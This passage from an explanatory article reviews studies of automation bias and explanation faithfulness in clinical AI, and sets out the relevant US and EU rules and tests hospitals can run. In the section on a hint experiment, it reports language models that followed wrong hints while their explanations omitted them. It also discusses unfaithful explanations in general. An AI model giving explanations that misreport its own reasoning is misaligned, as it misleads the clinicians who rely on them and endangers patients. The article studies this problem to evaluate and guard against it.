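Wrong suggestions can have a large effect by themselves. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with a suggested cancer-risk category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers assessed 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

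Clinicians may also trust an explanation because it resembles their own reasoning. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the skin lesion features that clinicians cited with those an AI system cited. When both had reached the same diagnosis, clinicians' trust rose slightly with the overlap (correlation 0.087).

Afolabi and colleagues had the three commercial models from their other experiments answer 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians rated the answers for logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, appropriate urgency and potential harm, without knowing which model had written them. Ten laypeople rated how useful, understandable and trustworthy the answers were. The physicians scored ChatGPT highest on most measures, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally well.

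The paper describes the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but none of the five scales measures faithfulness. In the hint experiment, the same models followed most of the wrong hints, and two of the models almost never mentioned a hint. Someone who read only their explanations would usually not have known that the model had been given a hint.

### Flawed advice from language models

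Training doctors to use AI does not fully protect them from its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course assessed six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for one group.

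The newsletter writer Patel reports that the group whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with sound advice. Patel calls this a reduction of 14 percentage points, which may be an adjusted estimate, since the two scores differ by 11.6. If both groups scored the same on the three cases without errors, the group with flawed advice would have scored about 23 points lower on the other three.

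The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the trial tested wrong advice and did not vary whether the explanation was faithful. The same is true of many such experiments. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers greatly reduced the benefit physicians got from language models, and that adding a chain of thought did not restore it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis despite containing errors.

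Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that retrieves medical documents and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions by themselves, then saw CORA's answers and sources. After judging whether each source supported CORA's answer, they could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

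| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Trusting a supported answer is sensible on average, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians saw support and on 65.8% of the others. The danger is the few wrong answers that also seem supported. But the second row contains only 48 decisions, and nobody randomized the support. Physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have been more likely to judge that a source supported its answer.

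A source can support an answer without having influenced it. The model might generate the answer from its training and then attach a relevant document. Chanda and colleagues note that an answer may not reflect the retrieved sources even when its citations look relevant, but they did not replace or remove documents to see whether the answers shown to physicians changed.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides contrary evidence. In the study, 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw a chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The chain-of-thought group followed wrong diagnoses in 30.4% of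 cases, about as often as the group with little or no explanation (25.0% to 30.6%). Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases.

Part of the benefit may come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote a chain of thought and 75% when it gave the standard output. Among cases where the outputs were equally correct in every format, the chain of thought no longer had a significant advantage. But this comparison left out many of the cases where an explanation could have made a difference, so it does not show that the chains of thought were useless.

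In the cases with a chain of thought, whenever the diagnosis was wrong, the chain contained an error that a radiologist could find. The heart failure case is dangerous because its explanation contains no such error, so the experiment does not show how radiologists would have responded to it.

### An experiment that would vary faithfulness

Researchers could measure the effect of faithfulness by using a model whose reasons they know, such as one that predicts pneumonia from age. They would show the same wrong prediction, for the same patient, to three randomly chosen groups of clinicians. One group would get no explanation, another would get the faithful explanation, "The bones suggest a patient over 80," and the third would get an unfaithful one, "Opacity in the right lower lobe suggests pneumonia."

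The difference between the first two groups would measure the benefit of a faithful explanation. Jabbour and colleagues estimated this benefit at 2.3 points for heat maps, but the estimate is uncertain. The difference between the first and third groups would measure the harm of an unfaithful explanation. The nearest available estimate is the 10.1 points in *Fool Me Once?*, though that study involved different clinicians and sentences of unknown faithfulness. If both estimates held up, avoiding misleading sentences would matter more than adding faithful ones.

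### Whether explanations should be required

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explainability methods cannot reliably explain a prediction for an individual patient. They recommended thorough validation instead and warned against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

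Amann and colleagues review arguments for and against explanations. Critics say that clinicians mainly want tools that work, and use many treatments whose mechanisms they don't fully understand. Post hoc explanations may rely on different features from the model, and a vendor can design an explanation that makes a biased system look fair. Defenders reply that explanations help to find errors, show whether a model relies on artifacts, and let doctors tell patients why they recommend a treatment. A third group would use only models that people can read directly, such as regressions or short lists of rules.

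One example is a Danish system that listens to emergency calls and warns the dispatcher of a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognize about 75% of these cases, and in a retrospective study the system recognized more of them, and faster. But in a randomized trial it brought no significant improvement, because dispatchers rarely acted on its alerts. They had no way to tell which part of the call had triggered an alert, and many alerts were false.

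An explanation might have made the dispatchers respond more often, but that would help only if they responded to true alerts. A fixed sentence such as "The caller describes abnormal breathing" could make them respond more often to true and false alerts alike. A faithful explanation would at least let the dispatcher ask the caller about the words that triggered the alert.

Validation would have caught some of these problems. Zech and colleagues found their network's shortcut by testing it on images from other hospitals, without using any explanation. The best example of a problem that validation could miss is the asthma score in Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model. Validation at any hospital that sends asthmatics straight to intensive care would have confirmed the pattern, but anyone reading the model's scores could see it.

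In that case, the readers were researchers with time to examine the whole model. Similarly, DeGrave and colleagues found the side markers by studying many heat maps and then editing images. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether a busy clinician can spot a fault from one map beside one prediction, which is much harder. This evidence supports requiring explanations, or readable models, for the people who test a system, but it gives much less support to showing an explanation with every prediction.

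Readable models also have drawbacks. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, say that simple transparent models often cannot handle complex images. How much performance is lost depends on the task. Predicting from named concepts did not reduce performance on Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays, but it lowered the AUC on Parveen and Zia's lung nodules. Amann and colleagues conclude that each system needs its own assessment, based on who will use it and what role it has in the decision.

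### What the rules require

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software is intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. Software that analyzes medical images cannot qualify, so an X-ray classifier remains a device whatever explanation it gives. A language model that recommends treatments based on a patient's notes might qualify.

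Whether this test requires faithfulness depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical grounds for a recommendation, an unfaithful explanation could pass, because a doctor can check the cited symptoms against the record and the treatment against a guideline, and reach her own conclusion. If it means whatever led the software to its recommendation, only a faithful explanation would pass. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on the test, revised in January 2026, recommends describing the software's method, data and validation in plain language, but sets no measure of faithfulness for individual explanations.

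The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes most AI in medical devices as high-risk. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them, and mentions the danger of relying too much on automated output. Neither article defines faithfulness or specifies how to test it. A vendor might meet Article 13's requirement by providing good information about accuracy and limitations, without explaining individual predictions. A regulator could still argue that a misleading explanation prevents users from interpreting the output correctly.

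Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision. It covers listed uses, including emergency calls and patient triage, so it could apply to a system like the Danish one. It does not cover a system just because it is a medical device. The right is also to an explanation of an organization's decision, and the organization could describe its own reasons accurately without knowing what produced the model's output.

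The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. On either timetable, the duties for medical devices do not yet apply in December 2026. For emergency triage, the original date has passed, so a hospital has to comply now unless the postponement has taken effect.

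### What a hospital can check first

Hospitals can test explanations for faithfulness even where the law does not require it. The easiest check is to ask the vendor whether the system makes its prediction before it writes the explanation, and whether the prediction can use the image or the notes directly. A vendor who calls a system "explainable" should be able to answer both questions. If either answer is yes, the explanation needs testing.

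In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) offer a useful scorecard for structuring further tests. They work at the FDA, but the scorecard is a research proposal, not a rule. It covers consistency (whether similar inputs get similar explanations), plausibility, fidelity (another word for faithfulness) and usefulness to the reader. In their example with synthetic mammograms, changing the radiation dose or rotating the image noticeably altered the heat maps, while the model's accuracy stayed stable. A hospital could repeat this test with images from its own scanners.

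A good plausibility score cannot replace a fidelity test. To test fidelity, hospital staff can take local cases and change one cue that should not matter, such as a side marker on an X-ray or the patient's education level in a note, then check whether the prediction changes and whether the explanation mentions the cue. They also need to rerun the unchanged cases as a control. If the cue changes the prediction in 30 cases and the explanation mentions it in all of them, the true omission rate could still be almost 10%. The test also covers only the cues that somebody thought to test.

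Hospitals will find few established methods for testing whether a model's explanations are faithful when it works from long patient records. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* rates faithfulness as the least developed part of evaluating clinical reasoning. Its search, which was not exhaustive, found only one clinical study that tested a model's stated reasons by removing parts of a case, and that study used exam questions. The vendor of a commercial model may withhold the model's hidden reasoning. It may also update the model, so a hospital should repeat its tests after every update.

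The hospital should then test the explanations on its own clinicians, using past cases with known diagnoses and including some wrong predictions. It should compare results with and without explanations, and report results for right and wrong predictions separately. In *Fool Me Once?*, overall accuracy did not differ between types of explanation, although explanations written as sentences made wrong suggestions more persuasive. Confidence signals are a possible alternative to explanations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial registered for 50 participants with a start date of January 2026, tests color-coded signals together with information about the model's usual accuracy.

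If the explanations fail these tests, the hospital can show the prediction alone. It could also keep the explanatory text but label it "Findings to check" instead of "Reason for prediction." That label would be accurate if the text lists relevant findings, even if it doesn't report what the model used. Clinicians might still find the text persuasive, so the hospital would need to repeat the same test on readers with the new label.
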